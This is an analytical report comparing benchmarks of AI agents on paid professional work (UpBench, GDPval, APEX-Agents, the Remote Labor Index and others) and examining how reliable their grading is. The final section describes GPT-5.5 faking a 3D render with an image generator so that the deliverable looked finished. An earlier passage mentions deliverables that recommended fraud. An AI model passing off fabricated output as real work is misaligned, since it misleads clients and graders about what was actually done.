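Upwork's researchers studied a wider range of work but kept to simple jobs. Their earlier paper, *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces* (Terzolo, Yi and colleagues), began with fixed-price jobs that had a single milestone, meaning one delivery and one payment. An automated "qualification agent" assessed which jobs were feasible, and people then checked a subset. Average payouts ranged from $35 to $250 a job. The study covered nine categories of work but gave initial results only for writing.

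UpBench followed in late 2025 with 322 jobs in eight fields. Upwork also publishes the UpBench results as the Human+Agent Productivity Index. Clients had paid for all of the jobs, again at a fixed price with a single milestone. VentureBeat reports that the jobs cost less than $500, and Upwork says 90% of the budgets were between $10 and $200. Upwork left out open-ended and highly complex jobs, which it says are typical of the vast majority of work on its platform. Upwork (2025) estimates that jobs as simple as those in UpBench account for less than 6% of client spending on the platform.

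Upwork also gives durations for the jobs, from nine hours to more than 100 days. These are probably calendar time, because the data that Yi and colleagues describe contain only the start and end of each contract. *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, a critical article on the study from People Managing People, takes the durations to mean that some of the jobs were substantial, but a small job, such as a $50 translation, can also take weeks if it waits in a freelancer's queue.

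Highly rated Upwork freelancers checked whether each job post contained everything needed to do the work and whether it revealed personal information. For each job that qualified, an expert wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria. Experts were instructed to write objective criteria that a grader could check within a minute or two, and not to use words such as "professional" or "high-quality". They labelled each criterion as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An agent completes a job only if it meets every critical and important criterion.

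One of Upwork's sample jobs is to copy a website's list of US bank branches into a spreadsheet. The rubric requires every bank on the site, eight fields for each one, clearly labelled columns, and data that match the source. These requirements are easy to check, but an agent can't meet them without visiting the website, and Yi and colleagues gave their agents no web access. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 ran in the same bare scaffold, which let them read text attachments and save files, but many of the clients' attachments were pictures.

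In another sample job, the agent has to find marketing managers at US app companies and list their email addresses, without web access. People Managing People notes that the agent failed both alone and with an expert's help. Nobody can look up current contacts without the web, so the failure is poor evidence about agents that have web access. The publication nevertheless presents it as a warning to companies that give such work to agents.

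The table gives completion rates for each agent, first working alone and then after one round of expert advice on the jobs it had failed.

| Field (number of jobs) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software development (19) | 68% → 84% | 58% → 74% | 53% → 63% |
| Data science and analytics (14) | 64% → 93% | 57% → 57% | 50% → 57% |
| Engineering and architecture (91) | 56% → 60% | 33% → 56% | 30% → 51% |
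| Writing (43) | 51% → 61% | 4% → 16% | 14% → 31% |
| Accounting and consulting (51) | 31% → 42% | 15% → 24% | 21% → 31% |
| Sales and marketing (59) | 32% → 47% | 17% → 31% | 7% → 24% |
| Translation (12) | 17% → 33% | 25% → 42% | 8% → 17% |
| Admin support (33) | 21% → 27% | 6% → 15% | 6% → 18% |
| All jobs (322) | 39.8% → 51.2% | 19.9% → 32.3% | 19.6% → 33.5% |

The counts for web development and admin support are the ones that fit the published percentages and the total of 322. The rates by field don't quite match the overall rates. Claude's first-attempt rates by field, weighted by the number of jobs, average 43%, but its published overall rate is 39.8%, and Yi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

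All three agents did best in web development and data analysis. Working alone, Claude completed 13 of the 19 web, mobile and software jobs, Gemini completed 11 and GPT-5 completed 10. After advice, they completed 16, 14 and 12 respectively. Gemini's 74% is its web-development rate after advice, though VentureBeat lists it among the results of agents working alone.

In data analysis, Claude went from 9 of 14 jobs (64%) to 13 (93%), a difference of four jobs. GPT-5 went from 7 to 8, and Gemini stayed at 8. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* has far more tasks, including data analysis, but each is a single prompt, and the model returns code or a final answer. An analyst working for a client may also have to find the right file, clean it and decide what the chart should show.

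Agents seem to have struggled with some kinds of structured business files. Yi and colleagues sorted all the rubric criteria by topic and compared them with the criteria that agents failed. Criteria about the structure and updating of financial reports made up 3.4% of the total but 7.5% of the failures. Those about spreadsheet rows and columns made up 7.5% of the total and 9.4% of the failures. Admin support had the lowest average rate of the eight fields, perhaps because data entry requires getting every row right, though the lack of web access may also have lowered the rate.

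### What expert advice added

When an agent failed a job, the expert wrote comments on the individual criteria. The agent then revised its deliverable, and an expert graded the new version against the same rubric. According to Upwork, the people who wrote the rubrics also graded the work and wrote the comments. An expert could therefore be judging whether their own comments had helped. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often two graders would agree.

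Upwork's claim that working with a human raised completion rates "by up to 70%" matches the overall result for GPT-5. It completed 63 of the 322 jobs alone and 45 more after advice, a relative gain of 71%. This raised its completion rate by 14 percentage points, but it still failed two-thirds of the jobs. Claude gained almost as many jobs, 37, but its relative gain was 29% because it had completed 128 alone. The 70% can't be the largest gain in any single field, since Gemini's completion rate in writing quadrupled from 4% to 16%.

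Some of the improvement might have come from simply having a second attempt. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never had the agents retry the failed jobs without advice, so they can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the retry. If GPT-5 had the same independent 19.6% chance of completing every job on each attempt, two attempts without advice would complete 1 − 0.804², or about 35%, of the jobs, slightly more than it completed with advice. If GPT-5 could instead always do some jobs and never do the others, a retry without advice would add nothing, and all of the improvement would be due to the advice. The effect of a retry is probably somewhere between these two cases, because some jobs are harder than others but an agent's output also varies from run to run.

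Yi and colleagues used a version of the pass@k formula to estimate what a third attempt would achieve. The formula treats attempts as independent and has no term for advice. They added a ceiling on the share of jobs an agent can ever complete, which they estimated at 57%. To do this, they fitted three unknowns to Claude's results after one, two and three attempts. Three unknowns can usually be adjusted to fit three results closely, so the 57% estimate is weak evidence of a real limit.

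In the coding experiment by Tan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash used plans from the small trained model. It solved 31 tasks that it had failed alone, but failed 17 that it had solved alone. Tan and colleagues credit the plans with all 31 gains. The 17 losses could come from bad plans, but they could also be ordinary variation between runs, in which case some of the gains are too. If the plans did help, useful programming advice doesn't have to come from a person.

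Some of the experts' comments may have supplied facts that the brief left out. In another of Upwork's sample jobs, a client wants a medical blog post and promises to send the topic and keywords later. The rubric requires the keyword "obesity", an exact title and several mentions of a particular doctor. An agent could not know these details unless they are in the PDF the client attached. An expert who points out that they are missing gives the agent information that a client would provide if asked.

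The agents may also have seen the rubrics before they started, in which case they would already have known about the doctor. In the procedure that Yi and colleagues publish, the agent has the rubric from the first attempt onward, but their description of the agent's inputs mentions only the job post, attachments and earlier submissions.

The completion rates leave out the expert's time. VentureBeat reports an average of 20 minutes for each round of review. People Managing People gives 14.5 minutes for runs with human help and 3.6 minutes for runs without it. The 14.5-minute average can't include a 20-minute review, so human help probably adds more time than these two figures suggest.

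Yi and colleagues do account for cost in a separate model. The expected net value of a method is sV − c, where s is its chance of success, V is the value of the finished job and c is the cost of using the method. A more expensive method with a higher chance of success becomes worthwhile once the job's value exceeds

V* = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁).

They conclude that agents should do cheap jobs alone and more valuable jobs with expert help, and that people should do the most valuable jobs without agents. They call the model illustrative and don't publish the costs they used.

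V* depends on how much the expert charges. If an expert who charges $60 an hour spends 20 minutes reviewing each of GPT-5's jobs, each review costs $20. The review raises the chance of success by 14 points, so V* is $20/0.14, or about $143, which is toward the high end of the $10 to $200 range that covers most of the jobs. The experts in the study had together earned a little over $1 million for 96,000 hours of work on Upwork, which suggests a rate nearer $10 an hour. At that rate, V* falls to about $24. People Managing People points out that Upwork tested only highly rated reviewers, so it is unknown whether a less experienced reviewer's advice would help as much.

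### Why two tests from one marketplace disagree

UpBench and the Remote Labor Index both tested GPT-5 in 2025, so its scores of 19.6% and 1.7%, respectively, are the fairest comparison between them. Agents in UpBench had only a bare scaffold, so better tools don't explain GPT-5's higher score there.

The most visible difference between the Remote Labor Index and UpBench is the size of the jobs. The projects that Mazeika and colleagues collected for the Remote Labor Index together represent more than 6,000 hours of work. Their median price is $200, while most UpBench jobs pay $200 or less. But size alone is a weak explanation for the difference in results, since newer agents did no worse on the long projects in the Remote Labor Index than on the short ones.

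The rules for choosing jobs probably matter more, because Upwork looked for jobs that an agent had a reasonable chance of completing, while Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects. The results are compatible if agents can do some of the simple jobs and almost none of the rest. If GPT-5 completed 19.6% of the simple jobs that make up 6% of Upwork's business, and nothing else, it would have done about 1% of that business. That is close to its 1.7% in the Remote Labor Index, but the match may be a coincidence because neither benchmark is a representative sample of the platform.

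Andrew Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat in 2025 that he did not think agents could even "scratch the surface" of more valuable work. The Remote Labor Index scores at the time supported his view. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the index's projects, so Upwork's limit on what work is feasible for agents is out of date.

The two benchmarks also require different kinds of files. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index produce a video, a 3D model or a set of drawings, and agents in 2025 often couldn't inspect such files. UpBench has no separate field for design, video or audio, and many of its criteria concern documents and spreadsheets. Its largest field is engineering and architecture, but most of those jobs are in areas such as civil and electrical engineering, where the product may be a calculation or a report. An agent that works mainly with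 text is more likely to succeed at such jobs than at an apartment redesign.

The difference in grading is the hardest to assess. In one of Upwork's sample jobs, a client asks for a fluent native speaker to translate a web page into Italian. The rubric covers the hyperlinks, the file format, the word count and the section at the end, but not whether the Italian is accurate or natural. A judge for the Remote Labor Index could fail a clumsy translation that meets every criterion in this rubric. Yi and colleagues warn that their rubrics don't capture taste, polish or communication with the client.

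The rubrics can also be too strict. The same translation has to contain 1,675 words and arrive as a PDF, although the client's post mentions about 1,600 words and no file format. In the Remote Labor Index, a judge can overlook a minor flaw that the freelancer's version shares. Yi and colleagues don't report how the original freelancers' work scores on their rubrics, so a professional's deliverable might fail some of them too. Neither group has published a comparison of the two grading methods on the same deliverables, which would show how much of the gap comes from the grading.

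The UpBench results also come entirely from 2025 models, so comparing them with the latest Remote Labor Index scores would be misleading. Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is higher than the 39.8% that Claude Sonnet 4 achieved alone on UpBench, but this doesn't show that whole projects are easier for agents than small jobs.

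## Tasks written by professionals and compared blind

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. It is designed to sample the desk work that professionals do for employers, rather than freelance jobs like those on Upwork. Experienced professionals write the tasks, and experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Scores are far higher than on the Remote Labor Index. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and by February 2026 the best figure was 74%.

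### How OpenAI chose the occupations and tasks

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024. In each sector they looked for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the largest total wages. They took each occupation's task list from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. The final list has 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

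Total wages depend on the number of workers as well as their pay, so the list includes concierges and rental clerks alongside software developers and lawyers. Occupations can also meet the 60% rule even if they involve a lot of work that no computer can do. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes a task in which the model takes the role of a police firearms training coordinator and has to write a report for the chief about buying new rifles. People in that job do write such reports, but they also teach officers to shoot.

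The task writers had at least four years' experience in their occupation and 14 on average. Fewer than one in ten applicants passed the selection process. Patwardhan and colleagues report in the ICLR 2026 conference version of their paper that the writers were paid at least $40 an hour. Each writer turned work from their own career into a request, usually with reference files, and supplied a finished deliverable. Reviewers checked each task five times on average.

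The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores come from these. Patwardhan and colleagues usually say that a task takes a professional seven hours, but their table for the public tasks lists a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5. They estimate the median task's value at $175, close to the $200 median price in the Remote Labor Index. The public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that the researchers count, or about 14%, so they leave out most of the work in these occupations, even without counting physical work.

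### Wins, ties and losses

Graders opened the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables by how well they fulfilled the request. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each occupation has only five tasks, which makes 45 comparisons per model. Transformer reports that graders usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to that of the human software developers, but five tasks are too few to support a conclusion about software development in general.

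The comparisons were not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the content, so some graders may have recognised a model by its style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The results give two different rates, depending on what happens to ties. Suppose two models each do ten tasks:

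| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 80% |

Model A has the higher win rate, but Model B has the higher win-or-tie rate. A manager who only needs work as good as a professional's would choose B, because it falls short less often. The choice of rate also affects real comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while the ordinary GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%, so Pro leads by ten points on wins but only three on wins or ties. Brand and Burnham prefer the win-or-tie rate because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work. But Epoch AI's GDPval page shows the win rate by default, so the number there may be much lower for the same model.

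A model as good as professionals would have a win-or-tie rate above 50%, because ties count in its favor. If two equally good professionals competed and graders called a tie 20% of the time, each would win 40% of the time and have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. GPT-5.2 Pro tied 14% of the time, so parity would be 57%. Its win-or-tie rate was 74%, and it won more than twice as often as it lost.

### From 13.7% to 74%

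| Reported | Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o (released in spring 2024) | 13.7% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| By February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 71% |
| By February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |

The GPT-4o figure comes from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Patwardhan and colleagues first described Opus 4.1's 47.6% as "just over half" of the tasks, then changed this to "just under half" for the conference. They found that OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly over time.

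On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The Remote Labor Index did not show this steady decline. GDPval's deliverables are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, so a longer task may contain more of the same kind of work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, has a table of professional-work benchmarks that does not include GDPval. Ratings for the newest models come instead from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and runs its own version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. Two models do the same task, an AI judge picks the better output or calls a tie, and the company converts the results into Elo ratings. In the first version the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 led with 1,428 points to Claude Opus 4.5's 1,399, according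 to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. By the usual Elo formula, a 29-point lead means the judge should prefer GPT-5.2's work about 54% of the time. These comparisons included no work by professionals, as Brand and Burnham point out, so the ratings can't give a win-or-tie rate against people.

The rating scale has also changed between versions. systems-analysis.ru's wiki page *GDPval-AA v2* describes human work as the anchor for the second version's scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale in September 2026, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points and uses a panel of judges. Claude Opus 5.5 is first on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866. The 266-point gap means that the panel should prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. This doesn't show how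 often Opus 5.5 beats a professional. Its rating is 467 points higher than Opus 4.5's, but the difference doesn't measure improvement because the two ratings are on different scales.

### What a model saves when someone checks its work

The models did GDPval's tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than the experts if only running time and usage fees count, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported. Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what happens if a professional reviews each deliverable and redoes the task whenever the model's version isn't good enough. The expected time is

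M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R the time to review its output, H the time a professional needs to do the task alone, and w the chance that the model's version beats the professional's. On the public tasks H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The professional saves 44 minutes, or 11%.

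The table shows speed relative to a professional working alone. A number below 1 means that using the model takes longer.

| Model | w | No review | One try, then redo | Retry until it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The cost advantage also shrinks when review is included. GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than a professional without review, but only 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times with unlimited retries.

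Reviewing takes so long that a model has to win about 28% of the time before it saves any time. If GPT-5.2 Pro, with its 60% win rate, needed the same running and review time as GPT-5, the one-try speedup would rise to about 1.5. Even a model that always won would make the professional only 3.6 times faster, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking each deliverable, so faster checking would help more than a faster model.

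The retry column is probably too optimistic. It uses the same average chance of success for every attempt at every task, but if a model can never do a particular task, the professional would have to review failed attempts indefinitely.

The one-try column may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a professional starts again after every loss. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases the second expert thought GPT-5's version was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% "catastrophic", such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Catastrophic failures therefore make up at most about one in fifty of all GPT-5's deliverables. The calculation leaves out their cost, although one could cost a firm more than it saved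 on the other forty-nine deliverables.

### Why plain text scored so badly

Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text deliverables, compared with 46% on PDFs, 45% on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint presentations, according to The Decoder. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. The lower rates on plain text are surprising, because language models work in text and have to write code to produce a spreadsheet.

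The Decoder suggests that layout and visual design influence the graders. A neat presentation can score higher even if its content is no better, while a plain email offers little besides content to judge. The two models' strengths fit this explanation. Claude was especially good at formatting and slide layout and led on every type of file, while GPT-5 followed instructions more closely and led on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues also prompted GPT-5 to check its pages as images before submitting them. The share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

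Some of this preference is legitimate, because clients want slides they can read. Patwardhan and colleagues deliberately let graders consider structure, style and appearance. The preference is a problem only if graders choose an attractive spreadsheet with wrong numbers over a plain one with the right numbers.

The tasks themselves may also explain some of the gap. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work. Brand and Burnham describe one public task, an email from a government service representative answering a question about a retirement savings plan. A person who has written such emails for years may be hard to beat, and a grader who reads only prose may notice the AI's style more easily. Plain-text tasks are also few, since PDFs, Excel files and "other" formats make up over 80% of the deliverables. Having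 graders compare the same content with and without formatting would separate the effect of layout from that of the task.

### Finding the right file in APEX-Agents

A GDPval task comes with only the files the worker needs. Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert contractors, made finding the right files part of the work in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). Teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers acted out 33 client projects, each over five to ten days. They took roles such as partner and associate, with one of them playing the client, and wrote the emails, spreadsheets and slide decks that such a project would produce. The files from each project, 166 on average, form a "world" in which the agent has to do 8 to 20 tasks.

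There are 480 tasks, 160 for each profession. One asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The agent has to take the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts with a particular date, and if it opens the wrong version of either file, it will get the wrong answer. Only 58 tasks require the agent to create or edit a file, and the rest need just a written answer. Agents have no web access. Experts who had not written the tasks tried 96 of them and took an average of 1.37 hours per task, far less than a typical GDPval task takes.

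Each task has a rubric of one to ten criteria, about four on average. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, checks them one at a time, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. Vidgen and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 747 criteria and found that it gave the same grade on 98.5%.

In the first results, from January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of tasks and GPT-5.2 passed 23.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 all scored just over 18%. While making their tasks harder, the task writers could test them on these three models. They may have removed tasks the models could do, which would lower the three models' scores relative to the others. This would help explain why Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro, though Flash also used about eight times as many tokens.

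Each agent tried each task eight times. If every attempt by Gemini 3 Flash had an independent 24% chance of passing, it would pass about 89% of tasks at least once and almost none all eight times. It actually passed 36.7% at least once and 13.4% every time, so it can do some tasks reliably and fails many others however often it tries. If GDPval's tasks are similar, a professional who keeps retrying will save less than Patwardhan and colleagues calculated.

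On APEX-Agents, the best agents scored about five to seven points lower on tasks that required a file than on those that needed only a message, the reverse of the pattern in GDPval. The APEX-Agents rubrics check for required content, so an attractive layout earns no points. The reversal suggests that appearance raised the scores for files in GDPval, but the evidence is weak because the two benchmarks also have different tasks.

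Brand and Burnham report that the best score by February 2026 was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released stronger models since then, so this figure no longer shows what agents can do. Newer scores may not be comparable because testers use different set-ups. For its leaderboard, Mercor runs models at their maximum reasoning effort on the latest version of the software. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents' tools, used default effort and a version from June, and says its scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. Artificial Analysis has its own version of the benchmark, APEX-Agents-AA, which it lists in *AI Model Evaluations*.

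### Whole workflows in Agents' Last Exam

Sun and colleagues wanted to test agents on long projects without paying people to grade the results. More than 250 experts helped build Agents' Last Exam, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and 150 of the tasks are public. Sun and colleagues calculate that GDPval covers 16 of these fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14, though they drew up the list of fields themselves.

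For most tasks, a program compares the agent's files with an expert's. It usually checks first whether the work meets a required condition. In a manufacturing task, for example, the agent may have to plan the path of a cutting tool, and it scores zero if the tool would collide with something. If the path is safe, the program measures how accurately the tool would cut the part. The benchmark therefore has both a mean score, which includes partial credit, and a full-pass rate, which counts only tasks with full marks.

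The table shows two of the leading results in three overlapping groups of public tasks. Codex is OpenAI's own scaffold, and Claude Code is Anthropic's.

| Group (tasks) | Codex with GPT-5.5: full pass / mean score | Claude Code with Fable 5: full pass / mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67) | 38.1% / 64.7% | 34.3% / 63.4% |
| Full-Spectrum (55) | 22.7% / 36.0% | 20.9% / 34.1% |
| Last-Exam (38) | 0.0% / 11.2% | 0.0% / 5.2% |
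| All public tasks | 24.0% / – | 22.0% / – |

Codex with GPT-5.5 had the highest overall full-pass rate. A few other combinations fully passed one of the 38 tasks in the hardest group (2.6%). Sun and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of the Claude Opus 4.7 failures they examined to misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. The agents often wrote a quick script where a specialist would have used professional software.

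OpenAI published higher scores in September 2026: 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Fable 5. OpenAI does not say whether these are full-pass rates or mean scores, but they are probably mean scores. Fable 5 is in both sets of results, and its 48.7% is closer to the average of its mean scores across the three groups, about 40%, than to its full-pass rate of 22.0%. OpenAI also used each model's best result across different levels of reasoning effort. Astra's lead over Opus 5 may be real, but these scores don't show that the share of tasks agents complete has risen from 24% to 59%.

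### Delegated tasks and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and APEX-Agents with the Remote Labor Index in February 2026.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them |
| Information supplied | Only what is necessary | Much more than necessary | Only what is necessary |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
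| Web access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

They consider GDPval's realism limited because the request explains everything and the agent has no irrelevant material to search through. A freelancer often starts with only a brief and a few files, but an office worker has to deal with many files, applications and half-finished tasks at once. None of the three benchmarks includes the employer's policies or strategy, which might rule out an otherwise good answer. In about 5% of GDPval tasks, the agent also has the benefit of hindsight. For example, one task asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

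The scores alone don't show how much the tidy set-up helps, because the three benchmarks differ in many other ways. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened versions and struggled to work out the missing context. A manager who wants results as good as those on GDPval may therefore have to write equally detailed instructions, which takes skill.

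This is why Brand and Burnham expect high scores to lead more to people delegating tasks than to AI replacing whole jobs, a shift they already see in programming. When GDPval came out, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, similarly predicted that people could "offload some of their work" to models, BusinessGhana reports. For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their profession and 28% on meetings and communication, so an agent that did all the core work would still leave about half the working week.

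A firm might respond by employing fewer people, each supervising more agents, and benchmark scores can't show whether it would. The one-shot format may also understate what newer agents can do. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra uses context to fill common gaps in its instructions and asks a question when the answer could change the result. If so, an agent that could message the client might do better on a vague request than it does in GDPval or APEX-Agents, where it has only the original prompt.

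## Checks on the grading

Every score in these tests is calculated from individual grades, so grading errors affect the overall score. Researchers have checked human judges, automated judges and software tests, and found reasons for caution about all three. Errors can raise or lower scores, but only some change which model scores best.

### How often human judges agree

In the Remote Labor Index, judges pass or fail an agent's work after comparing it with a freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly every deliverable failed, so judges could agree that often by chance. Suppose two judges ignore the work and each pass 2.5% of projects at random, the share that the best agent completed in 2025. Both would pass 0.06% of projects (0.025²) and both would fail 95.06% (0.975²), so they would agree on about 95.1%, slightly more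 often than the real judges did.

Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Calculating chance agreement requires knowing how often individual judges pass a project. The automation rates don't show this, because they are calculated after a majority vote and a further check. Two judges disagree when exactly one of them passes a project, so if they disagree on 5.6% of projects, their pass rates must average at least 2.8%. The table shows the kappa that 94.4% agreement between pairs of judges would give at three possible pass rates.

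| Share each judge passes | Chance agreement | Kappa | Chance that a second judge passes what the first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 | 7% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% |

The same 94.4% could therefore come from judges who almost never agree on a pass or from judges who usually do. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how many deliverables received zero, one, two or three passes from their three judges. Mazeika and colleagues also revised the judges' instructions until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects, but judges who failed every deliverable would also have met that target.

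The rechecks by Mazeika and colleagues are better evidence. The researchers looked again at every deliverable that the judges had passed, so wrong passes probably added little to the first scores. To look for wrong failures, two of them graded one deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found none that the judges should have passed. They give 5.8% as the upper limit for this kind of error, because if 5.8% of the verdicts had been wrong in this way, a sample of 50 would have had only a 5% chance of containing none. That limit is loose compared with the best agent's score of 2.5%. If judges had wrongly failed 5.8% of the projects that this agent appeared to fail, its true score would have been about 8.2%.

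Figures for agreement between judges would be more informative now, because two judges who each passed projects at random at Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate of 41.3% would agree only about 52% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement between judges to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

For the Elo ratings, judges compared two agents' work and either preferred one or called them even. Pairs of judges gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and had opposite preferences 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2%, one judge saw a difference and the other didn't. Mazeika and colleagues compare the 56.9% with a chance level of 33%, which assumes that judges use the three answers equally often. If judges answered at random but called 70% of comparisons even, they would agree 53.5% of the time and have opposite preferences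 4.5% of the time, close to the real figures. The share of ties is needed to tell how much better than chance the judges did.

GDPval's experts, who compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, agreed 70.8% of the time, counting partial agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the professional as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the model as 1, then subtract the difference between two experts' scores from 1. An expert who calls a tie therefore half agrees with one who prefers the model. The judges who compared agents for the Remote Labor Index agreed fully 56.9% of the time and half agreed 37.2% of the time, so they would score 75.5% by this formula, no worse than GDPval's experts. Experts who chose among the three answers at random with equal probability would score 55.6%.

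Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable because their grades have an order, although a weighted version exists for such grades. They also found that experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so grading gets harder as models improve.

Random grading mistakes don't necessarily favour any model. If graders pick the wrong winner in 20% of comparisons, a model that should win 80% of the time wins 68%, and one that should win 20% wins 32%. The better model still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 36.

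### An automated judge that passed too much

Human grading is slow and expensive, so testers want an AI model to do it. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index in 2026, using an agent that opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them, and judged whether a client would accept the AI's version.

The Center for AI Safety set the judge's pass mark using work by Manus 1.6 Max, GPT-5.2 and two older Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6. People had passed 3.3% of this work, or about 32 of 960 deliverables, and the researchers chose a mark at which the judge passed about as many. Matching the totals doesn't guarantee that the judge and the people passed the same deliverables. The researchers then ran the judge on two models whose work they hadn't used to set the pass mark.

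| Model | People's pass rate | Automated judge's pass rate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 2.3× |

The automated judge passed at least 28 of GPT-5.5's projects that people had failed, and at least 25 of Opus 4.8's. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order), and both new models scored well above the older ones. But it overstated the improvement. Opus 4.8 did almost six times as well as the earlier models by the judge's grades, compared with about 2.5 times as well by people's. An automated judge like this can help show which model is better, but not what share of the work a model can do or how fast that share is growing.

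Such a judge can miss fakes like the bathroom render in the apartment redesign. GPT-5.5 made it with an image generator, when software should have calculated it from the 3D model. The picture looked attractive, but the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in suitable software and compare its shapes with those in the picture. The Center for AI Safety points out that today's agents are weak at operating such software, so an AI judge has the same weakness.

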